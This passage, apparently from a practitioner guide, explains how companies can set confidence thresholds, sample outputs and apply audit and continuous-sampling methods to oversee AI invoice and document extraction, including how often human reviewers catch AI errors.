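| $400 | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| $1,500 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| $40,000 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

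A single threshold for all invoices is therefore wrong for most of them. A threshold of 98% would send many trivial invoices to clerks and let some very large ones through without review. The table's thresholds for the largest invoices require more precision than any available score has, so no company should pass a $40,000 invoice on the basis of a 99.98% confidence score. It is simpler and safer to have a person review every invoice above a set amount.

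### Why a well-calibrated score can still be useless

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 90% of outputs with a score of 90% are correct. Testers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group outputs by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.20 means the scores are off by 20 percentage points on average.

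Calibrated confidence scores aren't enough to decide which outputs a person should review. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme case of a system whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy. For example, an invoice reader that is right 81% of the time and always reports 81% confidence has no calibration error, but its score can't help a firm tell which invoices it misread.

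The score also has to rank correct outputs above wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, show that a confidence score can be well calibrated but poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. They gave a small language model mostly reading-comprehension questions, and it answered 81% correctly. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of only 0.07, but its AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.57. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether each answer was right. The classifier had a much worse calibration error, 0.22, but an AUROC of 0.88.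 A standard rescaling cut its calibration error to 0.006 without changing the ranking, but such rescaling cannot repair a poor ranking.

The ranking determines how much work a company can automate. The table shows the share of answers that could pass without human review using each score, at three levels of required accuracy.

| Required accuracy of automated answers | Trained classifier | Average probability of the answer's words | Stated confidence |
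|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 71.8% | 0% |
| 95% | 62.1% | 15.4% | 0% |
| 97% | 38.2% | 8.4% | 0% |

Stricter targets require people to review more answers, but a good score directs them to answers that are more likely to be wrong. At the 95% target, 43% of the answers in the classifier's review queue were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. Alves and Vermeersch suggest setting the target higher where errors cost more to reverse.

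### How well does stated confidence track errors?

Stated confidence is the easiest score to get, because a company only has to ask for it in the prompt. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on general questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. On the hardest version of a task about predicting lifespans, their average confidence was 34%, while the true probability of success was about 10%. This pattern is unhelpful for routing documents to reviewers, because the difficult ones most need review.

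How closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy varies widely between models and tasks. In *Op-Fed* (2025), which used transcripts of Federal Reserve policy meetings, GPT-5's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.20 on one task and 0.14 on another, and the smaller GPT-5 nano did better on both. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on logical proofs. For answers given with the highest level of confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy was under 1 percentage point for GPT-5.2, 5 points for Claude 4.5 Opus and 12 for Gemini 3.1.

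Confidence scores can also be too low. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) reports an average confidence of 0.781 for values that a document-reading system extracted from account statements, but an audit review found that all the values were correct. If the company had required people to check every value scoring below 0.9, they would have checked many correct values.

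Several studies have now measured ranking directly on invoices and receipts. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, tested two models on invoices and advertising order forms. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested GPT-4o on real invoices, where the model got 26% of fields wrong. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) used 800 shop receipts, and Claude Sonnet 5 read only 49% of the fields correctly. All three studies also trained a separate score that combined stated confidence or word probabilities with other evidence, such as where a value sits on the page.

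| Study | Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.55–0.74 | 0.91–0.99 |
| Kumar | GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Gurram | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The stronger model in the last row gave the most useful stated confidence, and today's best models may do better. On the same kind of receipts, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.61 and used 13 different confidence values. A company that switches to a cheaper model can therefore lose most of the value of its confidence score, even if accuracy hardly changes.

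Asking a model the same question several times doesn't solve the problem. Kumar found that agreement among five answers raised the AUROC only to 0.74, at five times the cost. Jin and colleagues point out that repetition reveals random errors but not systematic ones, where the model gives the same wrong value every time. Comparing answers from different models can help more (see the later section).

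### Setting a threshold on labelled data

To set a confidence threshold, the manufacturer needs past invoices that people have labelled with the right answers, based on the documents. It runs the AI on these invoices and sorts the results by confidence. It then finds the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate among items above it within the target, and tests that threshold on a second set of labelled invoices.

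The second test, on new records, is necessary because a threshold fits the quirks of the data used to choose it. *DelistBench* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had AI systems search the web to establish whether and when a company's shares had been delisted from an exchange. It set thresholds so that at most 5% of the automatically accepted records would be wrong. On new records, the error rate was 3.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash but 6.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

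The overall error rate also hid how often the systems got delistings wrong, because most of the accepted records were easy cases in which no delisting had happened. Where there had been a delisting, the systems accepted few records, and 44% to 71% of those had the wrong status, date or reason. An invoice system could likewise meet a 1% error target by handling thousands of routine invoices well, even if it got most credit notes wrong. The company should therefore measure errors separately for the rare items that matter most.

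Lonkar argues that the company must set its limits before it sees the test results. Otherwise, it may be tempted to relax them if the second test fails. If no threshold meets the limits with the staff available for review, the system isn't ready for automatic processing.

The labels used to set the threshold also need checking. Gurram had three people re-examine a sample of 149 accepted fields, and they found 2 errors, a rate of 1.3% against a target of 10%. The rate was low partly because the automatic grading used to set the threshold had marked many correct values as wrong, which made the threshold too strict. Grading that accepted wrong values would have made it too loose.

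### Methods that give a statistical guarantee

Selective prediction means letting a system decline some items so that it makes fewer errors on the rest. Conformal risk control adds a statistical guarantee about the remaining errors. It works with any model and any score, but it assumes that labelled and future items are exchangeable. In practice, this means that they come from the same mix of documents and that their order of arrival doesn't matter.

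One simple version adds one to both the number of errors and the number of accepted items before calculating the error rate. If 200 labelled fields score above a threshold and 15 are wrong, the rate is 16/201, or 8%, which meets a 10% target. The guarantee holds only on average over many repetitions of the whole exercise, so any particular threshold may miss the target.

A stricter method, Learn-Then-Test, tests each possible threshold against labelled data. The company uses a threshold only if the data is strong enough to reject the hypothesis that its error rate is above the target, after correcting for the number of thresholds tested. At the usual setting, there is at most a 10% chance that the chosen threshold's error rate is above the target.

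Gurram measured the downside of the stricter guarantee. The target error rate was 10%, and each result comes from 40 random splits of the receipts into labelled and test sets.

| Guarantee | Fields accepted | Actual error rate | Trials that missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average only | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| With 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, corrected for errors that cluster | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
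| With 90% confidence, counting whole receipts | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The first row also benefits from a better confidence score, so the guarantee doesn't account for the whole drop. A controller told that a method "controls the error rate at 10%" should still ask whether it does so only on average, because the average-only version missed the target almost half the time.

The correction in the third row is needed because fields on the same receipt tend to be wrong together. A smudge can spoil every field on a receipt, so 1,000 fields from 100 receipts contain much less information than 1,000 fields from 1,000 receipts. In Gurram's data, clustering roughly halved the effective size of the labelled sample. Training the score and setting the threshold on the same data, another common mistake, raised the error rate to 12.7%, and 95% of the trials missed the 10% target.

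A company can check in advance whether its target error rate for unreviewed outputs is realistic. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the smallest share of outputs that people must review as (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the system's overall error rate and α is the target. With 24% errors and a 10% target, people must review at least 15.6% of outputs, even if the score used to select them separates errors from correct outputs perfectly. Real scores are less accurate, so the actual share will be higher.

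*VERA-8B* (2026) describes a model that assesses audit risk from company filings. It handled 258 of 310 test filings automatically, with an error rate of 1.94%. The system still issued no certificate to guarantee its performance, because the labelled evidence didn't meet the required statistical standard. Such a system should withhold the certificate in this situation, since a company might otherwise treat one good test as proof that the model is reliable.

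The OCBC method of Jin and colleagues could approve 49% to 72% of fields at a 10% error target when it used a trained score, but only 0.1% to 7% when it used stated confidence alone. A 10% target is very loose for payments, and at 5% the share for real invoices fell to 28%. These error rates apply to single fields, but an invoice match needs the right supplier, order number, quantity and price. If each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 19% of invoices will contain at least one error, so the manufacturer should set its target for the whole match.

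All these guarantees weaken when the documents change. Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the models' usual error rate was above the target, and the thresholds missed the target in 14. Continually adjusting the threshold helped with gradual changes but not with these abrupt ones. To use that method, a company must also check whether each accepted output was right.

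Alves and Vermeersch saw a similar effect when they tested their classifier on six new sets of questions. It still ranked answers fairly well, but the accuracy of answers above the old threshold fell from 95% to 88%. Even with a new threshold, the share they could automate at 95% accuracy dropped from 62% to 21%.

### The scanned faxes

In COSO's "Disappearing Clause" case, a legal team's AI tool struggled with the scanned faxes in its files. The team added a classifier that identifies document types, along with confidence thresholds that send low-confidence faxes to a person. Reviewers also had to confirm each extracted clause before anyone based a legal decision on it.

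The classifier matters because a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose a system accepts 9,000 clean PDFs with 1% errors and 1,000 faxes with 15% errors. Overall, 2.4% are wrong, which meets a 3% target, but nobody should rely on the fax results. With a separate threshold for faxes, the team can require higher confidence before accepting them or send them all to a person.

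Scan quality can also predict errors better than the model's own confidence, because a model can copy badly scanned text with high confidence. Kumar trained one score only on evidence from the text-recognition software and another only on the language model's word probabilities. The text-recognition score was slightly better at separating correct fields from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.880.

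Separate thresholds require enough labelled documents for each group. When Gurram grouped the receipt fields by how clearly each value appeared in the source, the share accepted under the strict guarantee rose from about 9% to 17%. On a smaller collection of forms that the model read more accurately, similar grouping reduced the share accepted from 28% to 15%. Separate thresholds are therefore most useful when the groups differ a lot and the company has many labelled examples of each.

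### Threshold creep and who may change a threshold

Emett and colleagues list "threshold creep leading to over-automation" among the main risks of automated reconciliation. The creep usually starts with a review backlog. When clerks fall behind at month-end, someone lowers the threshold by a point to shrink the queue. Nothing visibly goes wrong, and a few months later the threshold is lowered again.

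Suppose the manufacturer starts with a threshold of 98% and posts 6,000 matches automatically, of which 18 are wrong. After four small cuts to the threshold, it posts 8,500, of which 68 are wrong. The overall error rate is still only 0.8%, but 50 of the 2,500 newly automated matches are wrong, a rate of 2%. If each error costs $400, reviewing one of these matches would save $6.40 on average and cost $6, so the manufacturer has automated matches that were worth reviewing. Anyone who proposes a lower threshold should show the error rate among the items it would newly let through.

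The same threshold can also produce different results if a vendor updates the model, changing what a 98% score means, or if part of the system fails. In Gurram's study, the software once silently skipped a step that compared each value with its source text. The number of distinct scores fell from 1,702 to 257, and the share of fields that the strict method could accept fell from 3.0% to 0.1%. That failure sent more work to people, but a different failure could let more errors through. Emett and colleagues advise companies to watch for shifts in the distribution of confidence scores, especially when document formats change.

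They also want companies to lock the settings, keep a register of thresholds, have several people approve each change, and log the evidence for it. Elggren and colleagues treat thresholds like other controlled settings, with versions, tests and approvals.

Neither publication names the people who should approve a change to the threshold. At the manufacturer, the head of accounts payable could propose one but shouldn't be able to make it alone, because a shorter queue makes the department look better. Someone outside the department should test the new threshold on labelled invoices that weren't used to choose it, and the controller should approve it. Raising the threshold is less dangerous because it only sends more items for human review. The head of accounts payable could reasonably be allowed to do that immediately, and to return to full review after serious errors (see the next section).

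## How many outputs must be sampled, and what does a clean sample show?

A company that lets most AI output through without review can still estimate its error rate by re-performing a random sample. The sample size depends on the tolerable error rate, which is the highest rate at which the company would still rely on the control, and on how sure the company wants to be that the true rate is lower.

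### The smallest sample that can pass

If a share p of the passed items is wrong, n randomly chosen items will all be correct with probability (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 5%, a sample of 10 will be clean 60% of the time, so a clean sample of 10 is very weak evidence that the error rate is below 5%. A sample of 59 will be clean less than 5% of the time. A clerk who checks 59 randomly chosen items and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

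For any other tolerable rate and level of confidence, the smallest sample is

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable error rate)

rounded up. It works only if the clerk finds no errors at all.

| Tolerable error rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the number of checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the tolerable rate, so a rate one-tenth as high requires ten times as many checks. Population size hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of the population. For a tolerable rate of 5%, the manufacturer would need 59 checks whether it had 9,200 passed invoices or 92,000. For a rate of 0.1% on 9,200 invoices, it would need about 2,400 checks instead of 2,995, because the sample would cover a quarter of the invoices.

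A 95% confidence level means that if the true error rate were 5% or more, at most one sample in 20 would be clean. It is not a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%, though auditors tend to read it that way, according to the FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, a 2023 study of seven large UK audit firms. The difference matters when there is already reason to doubt the model. Suppose that, before any sampling, the evidence gives a 90% chance that a new model is wrong 5% of the time and a 10% chance that it is wrong 0.4% of the time. After a clean sample of 60, there is still about a 35% chance that the model's error rate is 5%.

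### Forty errors among 9,200 items

In the earlier example of 10,000 matches, the AI passed 9,200 items, of which 40 were wrong. A random sample of 60 finds none of the 40 about 77% of the time. The clerk can then correctly report that the error rate is below 5%, since the actual rate is 0.43%. But 5% of 9,200 is 460 errors, so "we tested 60 and found nothing" is far from enough evidence for a controller to conclude that the matches are fine. The clerk would have to check about 660 items for a 95% chance of finding even one of the 40 errors.

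A better starting point is the loss the company can bear. If each wrong match costs $400 and the manufacturer can tolerate losing $18,400 a month through passed items, it can accept 46 errors, or 0.5% of 9,200. The formula then gives 598 checks. If a proper check against the documents costs $20, the sample costs about $12,000 a month, which is a lot to spend on measuring a loss of at most $18,400.

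The manufacturer could spread the work over a year by checking 50 items a month and combining the results. A year of clean samples would support the 0.5% limit if the AI and the documents stayed the same throughout. The manufacturer would have much weaker evidence in the first few months.

### What audit samples are for

Auditors have used samples of about this size for decades. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, gives an example with a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. If an auditor finds no deviations in 60 items, the risk that the true rate is higher than 5% may be acceptably low. The standard binds auditors, not companies checking their own AI, and the 60 items are an example rather than a minimum.

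GAO (2026), the audit agency of the US Congress, uses a sample of 45 items in its *Financial Audit Manual* for the same 5% limit at 90% confidence. The seven UK firms sample 10 to 60 items for a control that operates many times a day if they expect no deviations. The FRC notes that the extremes are for special cases, such as a low-risk control from which the auditor wants little assurance. The table shows the limit that a clean sample of each size supports at 95% confidence and what that limit would mean for the manufacturer.

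| Clean sample | Error rate could be as high as | Errors among 9,200 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 2,400 |
| 25 | 11% | About 1,000 |
| 45 | 6.4% | About 590 |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 450 |

These samples are reasonable in an audit because they are used to estimate the rate of deviations rather than misstatements. A deviation is a case in which someone did not carry out the control as prescribed, such as GAO's example of an invoice that no authorised person approved and initialled. Most such invoices are still correct, so the PCAOB expects the rate of misstatements to be lower than the rate of deviations.

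Suppose clerks skip 5% of their reviews, and 1% of the invoices are wrong. The skipped reviews let through 5 wrong invoices in 10,000. If an AI instead gets 5% of its matches wrong and nobody reviews them, 500 wrong invoices in 10,000 get through. The auditor's 60 items could support a 5% limit in both cases, but that limit allows a hundred times as many wrong invoices in the second.

GAO says 90% confidence is generally enough for control tests because auditors also learn about the same controls from inquiries, observation, walk-throughs and direct tests of the accounts. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less for an auditor who relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more for one who also gets assurance from other tests of the control. A company whose only check on passed items is a monthly sample should use a stricter limit than either.

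The customary sample sizes for less frequent controls are even easier to misuse. The UK firms test two to four occurrences of a monthly control. The manufacturer's matching runs once a month, but because a generative model does it, each match should count as a separate occurrence. Two runs could reasonably be a sufficient sample if the matching followed a fixed rule.

### When the sample contains an error

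A company that expects a few errors should plan a larger sample. In GAO's table, an auditor using a 5% limit and 90% confidence can accept one deviation in 78 items, two in 105, three in 132 or four in 158. Similarly, two of the UK firms can accept no deviations in 25 items or one in 40.

The auditor has to choose the sample size before looking at the results. Suppose a clerk checks 45 items, finds one error, and then checks 33 more to use the table's row for 78 items, which allows one error. If the true error rate is 5%, a clerk who follows this practice accepts the control 14% of the time instead of the intended 10%, because a first sample with one error gets a second chance. Extending the sample again raises the risk further. GAO tells auditors not to evaluate added items with the standard table and generally to consult a sampling specialist first.

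In the PCAOB's example, two deviations in 60 items may be enough for the auditor to conclude that the risk is too high. The example doesn't cover a sample with exactly one deviation. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain at most one deviation about 19% of the time, so an auditor who accepts one deviation takes roughly four times the risk of an auditor who accepts none.

Even when the company only wants an estimate, finding just a few errors leaves a lot of uncertainty. The earlier 5% sample of passed items would typically find two errors, which is consistent with a total of about 7 to 125 at 90% confidence. The company would know that it probably doesn't have 400 errors, but it couldn't tell whether this month was worse than the last.

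### Selecting by money instead of by item

A random sample of invoices gives a $40 invoice and a $400,000 invoice the same chance of selection. Monetary unit sampling instead gives every dollar the same chance, and the clerk checks the invoice that contains the selected dollar.

Suppose the 9,200 passed invoices total $23 million, and the manufacturer can tolerate $230,000 of overstatement, or 1%. The formula gives 299 selections at 95% confidence. The clerk lists the invoices with a running total and divides $23 million by 299, which gives an interval of about $77,000. The clerk then picks a random dollar within the first interval and selects the invoice that contains it, and does the same for every 77,000th dollar after that. An invoice for more than $77,000 is certain to be selected. An invoice for $40,000 has a 52% chance, and one for $400 has a 0.5% chance. In an ordinary random sample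 of 299 invoices, every invoice would have a 3% chance, whatever its amount.

If the clerk finds no overstatement, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the total is below $230,000. If the clerk does find one, the size of the invoice determines how to project it. In GAO's example, the interval is $300,000 and the sample contains two errors:

- A $500,000 item is overstated by $50,000. The item is larger than the interval, so it was certain to be selected and represents only itself. The projected error is $50,000.
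- A $1,000 item is overstated by $100, or 10%. It represents a whole interval, so the projected error is 10% of $300,000, or $30,000.

The total projected error is $80,000, to which the auditor adds an allowance for sampling uncertainty. The $100 error accounts for more than a third of the projection, so it is not trivial.

The FRC put the same case into the sample size calculators of all seven firms. The balance was £31.5 million, the auditor could tolerate £1.2 million of misstatement, and there was no other evidence to rely on. The calculators gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 items. The formula above gives 78 at 95% confidence, so the firms' results are close to the formula's when the inputs are the same. In practice, the inputs vary, and the FRC found audit teams that had overestimated their evidence from other procedures and so tested too few items, usually with little or no written explanation.

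Monetary unit sampling is better at finding overstated amounts than understated ones. If the AI misreads a $90,000 invoice as $9,000, the invoice's chance of selection falls from 100% to 12%. To find understated amounts, GAO recommends sampling from a related population in which the missing money would appear, such as payments made after year-end. The manufacturer could also weight its sample by purchase order amounts, which the AI did not produce. Monetary unit sampling suits populations with few errors. GAO's auditors use it when they expect at most 10% of items to be wrong and switch to another method above 30%.

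Weighting a sample by transaction value is wrong for some controls. A bank that sampled closed money-laundering alerts this way would rarely look at the small transfers that criminals use to avoid attention.

### Why a risk-chosen sample cannot be projected

When a clerk checks the 200 riskiest of the 800 exceptions, as in the earlier example, 40 of them, or 20%, might be wrong. Applying that rate to all 800 exceptions would give an estimate of 160 errors when there are only 60, and applying it to all 10,000 matches would give 2,000 when there are only 100.

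The opposite mistake, assuming the safer items are correct because the 200 riskiest are, is more dangerous. The inference is sound only if the risk ranking is right, and a ranking that missed a new kind of error would give the same clean result. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, therefore bars auditors from projecting results from specifically chosen items to the entire population. GAO has the same rule, and expects the auditor to do other work on the remaining items unless they are immaterial or other tests have already provided enough assurance.

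A company can check riskier items at a higher rate and still project errors to the whole population if every item has a known chance of selection. Suppose the manufacturer identifies 200 passed invoices from new suppliers and checks a random 100 of them, plus a random 90 of the other 9,000. The clerk finds five errors in the first sample and one in the second.

Each checked invoice in the first group represents two invoices, and each one in the second represents 100. The estimate is 5 × 2 + 1 × 100 = 110 errors. Without the weights, six errors in 190 checks would give an estimate of 290. The weighted estimate is still rough, because a single error in the second group adds 100 to it. Weighting cannot account for items that had no chance of selection, such as passed items when only exceptions are sampled.

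The selection also has to actually be random. The FRC found that some audit teams had recorded their selection as "random" when it was haphazard, meaning they had picked items by hand without a fixed method. People who pick by hand may, for example, avoid documents that are hard to find. AI systems usually keep a complete electronic log of their outputs, so reviewers have little reason not to use a random number generator.

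Errors that leave no output, such as the missing accrual, require a sample from a list other than the outputs. An auditor can look for unrecorded supplier debts by sampling later payments, as the PCAOB suggests. The manufacturer could sample deliveries from the warehouse's records and look for the matching invoice or accrual for each.

### Errors that come in groups

In one of COSO's examples, an operations team used generative AI to combine shipping data from several carriers. When one carrier changed its data format, the fuel surcharges disappeared from the cost reports. Emett and colleagues report that the team added a nightly check for missing fields.

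Now suppose that all 40 wrong matches among the manufacturer's 9,200 passed items come from one supplier, whose new template the AI misreads every time. The AI is still 99.6% accurate overall, and a random sample of 60 items from the whole month would miss the problem 77% of the time. A clerk who checked a single invoice from this supplier could have found it.

The 77% is the same whether or not the 40 errors share a cause, as long as the clerk selects each invoice at random from the whole month. Shared causes do change the figure if the clerk instead pulls 10 invoices from each of 30 suppliers because that is quicker than finding 300 separate ones. If the AI gets each supplier's template either always right or always wrong, those 300 checks provide no more information than checking one invoice from each supplier.

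For less extreme cases, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items taken from each group and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group. With 10 invoices per supplier and a correlation of 0.5, 300 checks provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. A clean result then supports an upper limit on the error rate of about 5% instead of 1%.

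Shared causes also make it risky to apply September's result to October. If one supplier redesigns its invoices, 300 errors can appear overnight, and September's sample will contain no evidence about the new design.

The usual remedy is stratified sampling, in which the company divides the items into groups and samples each group separately. The PCAOB allows auditors to do this but requires them to project each group's errors separately and add the results. For AI output, the most useful groups contain items that are likely to fail together, such as those with the same document type, supplier template, language or model version. Emett and colleagues suggest tracking accuracy by document type and template.

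GAO's advice on organisations with several offices also works well for deciding when to sample groups separately. An auditor may treat the offices as one population if their controls are parts of one system. Relevant factors include how uniform the controls are, how much central oversight they have and whether local staff can make significant changes. Invoices processed by two versions of a model do not meet that test. If the vendor updates the model near the end of the month and only 200 of the 9,200 items go through the new version, a random sample of 60 will contain only one or two of them on average, so the new version needs its own sample.

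Stratifying can require many checks. To show that the error rate is below 5% in each of 20 document types, the manufacturer needs 59 clean checks for each, or 1,180 in total. Most templates can be checked with smaller samples, because the main danger is that the AI gets a template badly wrong. If the AI misreads half of a template's invoices, a random sample of five will include at least one misread invoice 97% of the time. A sensible plan is to check a few invoices from every template each month, plus a random sample of the whole population to find scattered errors. The manufacturer can keep the larger samples for new templates and those that account for the most money.

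When a clerk finds an error, its cause affects how far to project it. Suppose the clerk traces one wrong match to a redesigned template. GAO requires auditors to project every misstatement unless they have highly persuasive evidence that it isn't representative, so finding the cause and fixing the template aren't enough to call the error isolated and report an otherwise clean sample. Even with such evidence, auditors must test for the same type of error elsewhere, evaluate the unusual error and the rest of the sample separately, and get the audit director's approval. For the manufacturer, that means checking every invoice with the redesigned template and looking for other suppliers who changed theirs.

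### Dodge's plan for switching between full checking and sampling

All these methods give a result for a batch that already exists. A company also needs a rule for when to relax its checking and when to tighten it again. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published such a rule for factory production lines in 1943. *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (Mikami, 1956) describes its purpose as holding defects in accepted output to "some prescribed low figure".

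The plan has two settings, i and f, and Shankar and Mohapatra (1994), in *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan*, set out its steps:

1. Check every item until i items in a row are right.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the items, selected without bias.
3. After any error, go back to checking every item until i in a row are right again.
4. Correct every error found.

Suppose the manufacturer sets i at 100 and f at 5%, and 1% of the AI's matches are wrong. The probability of 100 correct matches in a row is 0.99^100, or 37%. The clerks restart the count after each error, so on average they check 173 matches before they complete such a run. They then check one match in 20 and find an error after an average of 2,000 matches, of which they have checked 100. A complete cycle therefore covers 2,173 matches, and the clerks check 273 of them, or about 13%.

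If the AI gets 5% of matches wrong, the chance of 100 correct matches in a row is only 0.6%. On average, the clerks check 3,358 matches before they can start sampling, and then find an error 400 matches later. Overall, they check about 90% of all matches.

In general, if p is the error rate, the share that people check is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

The next table applies this formula to 10,000 matches.

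| AI's error rate | Share checked | Errors before review | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 10 | 9 |
| 1% | 13% | 100 | 87 |
| 2.5% | 40% | 250 | 150 |
| 5% | 90% | 500 | 51 |

The plan leaves fewer errors when the AI is wrong 5% of the time than when it is wrong 1% of the time, because at 5% the clerks check almost everything. The most errors remain when the AI's error rate is about 2.5%. About 150 are then left, or 1.5% of outputs, a maximum called the average outgoing quality limit. The plan therefore protects against deterioration, but it is a poor way to remove errors from a system that already works fairly well, since at a 1% error rate it leaves 87 of every 100 errors.

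It also requires enough staff. At $20 per check, reviewing 10,000 matches costs about $25,000 at a 1% error rate and $180,000 at 5%. A company that can't afford $180,000 should decide beforehand to stop using the AI if the error rate gets that high. Otherwise, it will be tempted to suspend the plan when the plan is most useful.

### When the plan's assumptions fail

The 1.5% limit assumes that the AI's error rate is constant and its errors are independent, a condition that Derman, Johns and Lieberman call "statistical control" in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*. Errors that come in groups violate this condition. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that Dodge's procedure still guarantees a limit without statistical control, but a different one.

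In a bad case, the error rate can be more than ten times the calculated limit. Suppose 100 matches in a row are right, so the clerks switch to sampling, and then a misread template makes every match wrong. The clerks have a 5% chance of checking each match, so on average they find the fault after 20 matches, and they correct one of them. If this cycle repeats, 19 errors remain in every 120 matches, or about 16%.

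Several combinations of i and f give the same limit under Dodge's assumptions, but some protect better than others against such sudden failures. According to tables by Shankar and Mohapatra, a company that wants a 1% limit could check everything until 108 items in a row are right and then sample about 10%, or wait for 221 in a row and then sample about 1.8%. In the bad case above, the first plan would leave about 7% errors and the second about 20%. A larger f is therefore safer for AI output, even though a long clean run looks more reassuring.

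The plan also doesn't require clerks to recheck earlier matches. If a clerk finds a wrong match in the sample and the cause is a misread template, the rule tightens the checking of later matches but leaves earlier ones from the same template in the accounts. The next 100 matches may not include that supplier, so the clerks could return to sampling before anyone has fixed the cause. The manufacturer should add its own rules that, after an error, clerks check earlier matches with the same template or cause and don't return to sampling until someone has explained the error. For suppliers that send many invoices, it can run a separate plan for each template.

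Finally, Dodge assumed that inspectors notice every error they see. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time but clerks notice only half of the errors they see, the plan responds as if the error rate were 2.5%. The clerks then check 40% of the matches instead of the 90% they would check if they noticed every error, and about 400 of the 500 errors get through. A later section covers how often reviewers notice errors.

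### Starting again after a model or prompt change

A run of correct matches is evidence only about the system that produced them. When the company or its vendor changes the model, the clerks have no evidence about the new version, but under Dodge's original rules they would keep sampling 5% of matches until they found an error. If the new version were wrong 5% of the time, about 400 matches would have gone through by then, about 20 of them wrong.

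The manufacturer should therefore go back to full checking whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the software that reads scanned pages or the data that the model retrieves, and continue until 100 matches in a row are right. At a 1% error rate, this takes an average of 173 checks. A version that is wrong 5% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of getting its first 100 matches right. The chance rises to 37% for a version that is wrong 1% of the time, so a clean run is good evidence that the error rate is below 5% but weak evidence that it is below 1%.

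Dodge's plan has no such reset, but COSO's guidance contains similar precautions. Emett and colleagues want companies to review the system when a vendor updates a model or a document format drifts. In their example of a model that monitors expense claims, the company retrains it if it misses too many bad claims or flags too many good ones. People then compare the new and old versions side by side, and the control's owner and the reviewers sign off before the new one goes live. This comparison can find faults before any wrong output reaches the accounts, while the reset catches faults that appear only on live documents.

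Changing one sentence in a prompt can affect every invoice, so even small changes need a reset. If such changes are frequent, it is better to group them into one release a month than to exempt them as too minor.

A vendor may also change its model without telling anyone. The company can require notice in the contract and record the model version with every output. It can run the same 50 old invoices through the system each morning and compare the answers with the known correct ones. A few differences may be normal for a generative model, but if there are clearly more than usual, the clerks should return to full checking that day.

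## How often do human reviewers catch AI errors?

In the earlier example of 10,000 matches, the reviewer caught 90% of the errors. In the largest recent experiment with finance staff, the catch rate was 41%. Catch rates vary widely with the task, the time allowed and what reviewers can compare the output with, so a company has to measure its own rather than rely on a published study. The most direct way is to plant known errors.

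### Managers, bankers and accountants

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave 813 managers in finance and human resources five documents with built-in errors and 20 minutes to review as many as possible. The finance managers, about half of the sample, reviewed budget documents. Managers who believed they had drafted the documents with an AI tool and who submitted a review caught an average of 41% of errors. About 71% of the problems they flagged were real errors.

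If the manufacturer's clerks also caught only 41% of errors, checking all 10,000 matches would leave 59 of the 100 errors instead of 10. A $6 review would then break even at a potential loss of about $2,900 instead of $1,500. The 41% is only a rough guide, because the scenario was invented, four minutes per document is not much time, and clerks who check one invoice against one order have an easier job.

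Wiles and colleagues told another group of managers that a human employee, rather than AI, had written the same documents, and the catch rate was practically the same. Much of the problem may therefore be with reviewing in general rather than with reviewing AI's work.

A third group heard that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee under their supervision. This made no difference on average, but the catch rate fell from 37% to about 30% among managers whose companies list AI agents on their organisation charts (23% of managers in the initial survey). These managers also assigned less of the responsibility to themselves and asked for a second reviewer more often. They had been more likely than other managers to say that they review AI content thoroughly, so a company shouldn't rely on what reviewers report about their own care.

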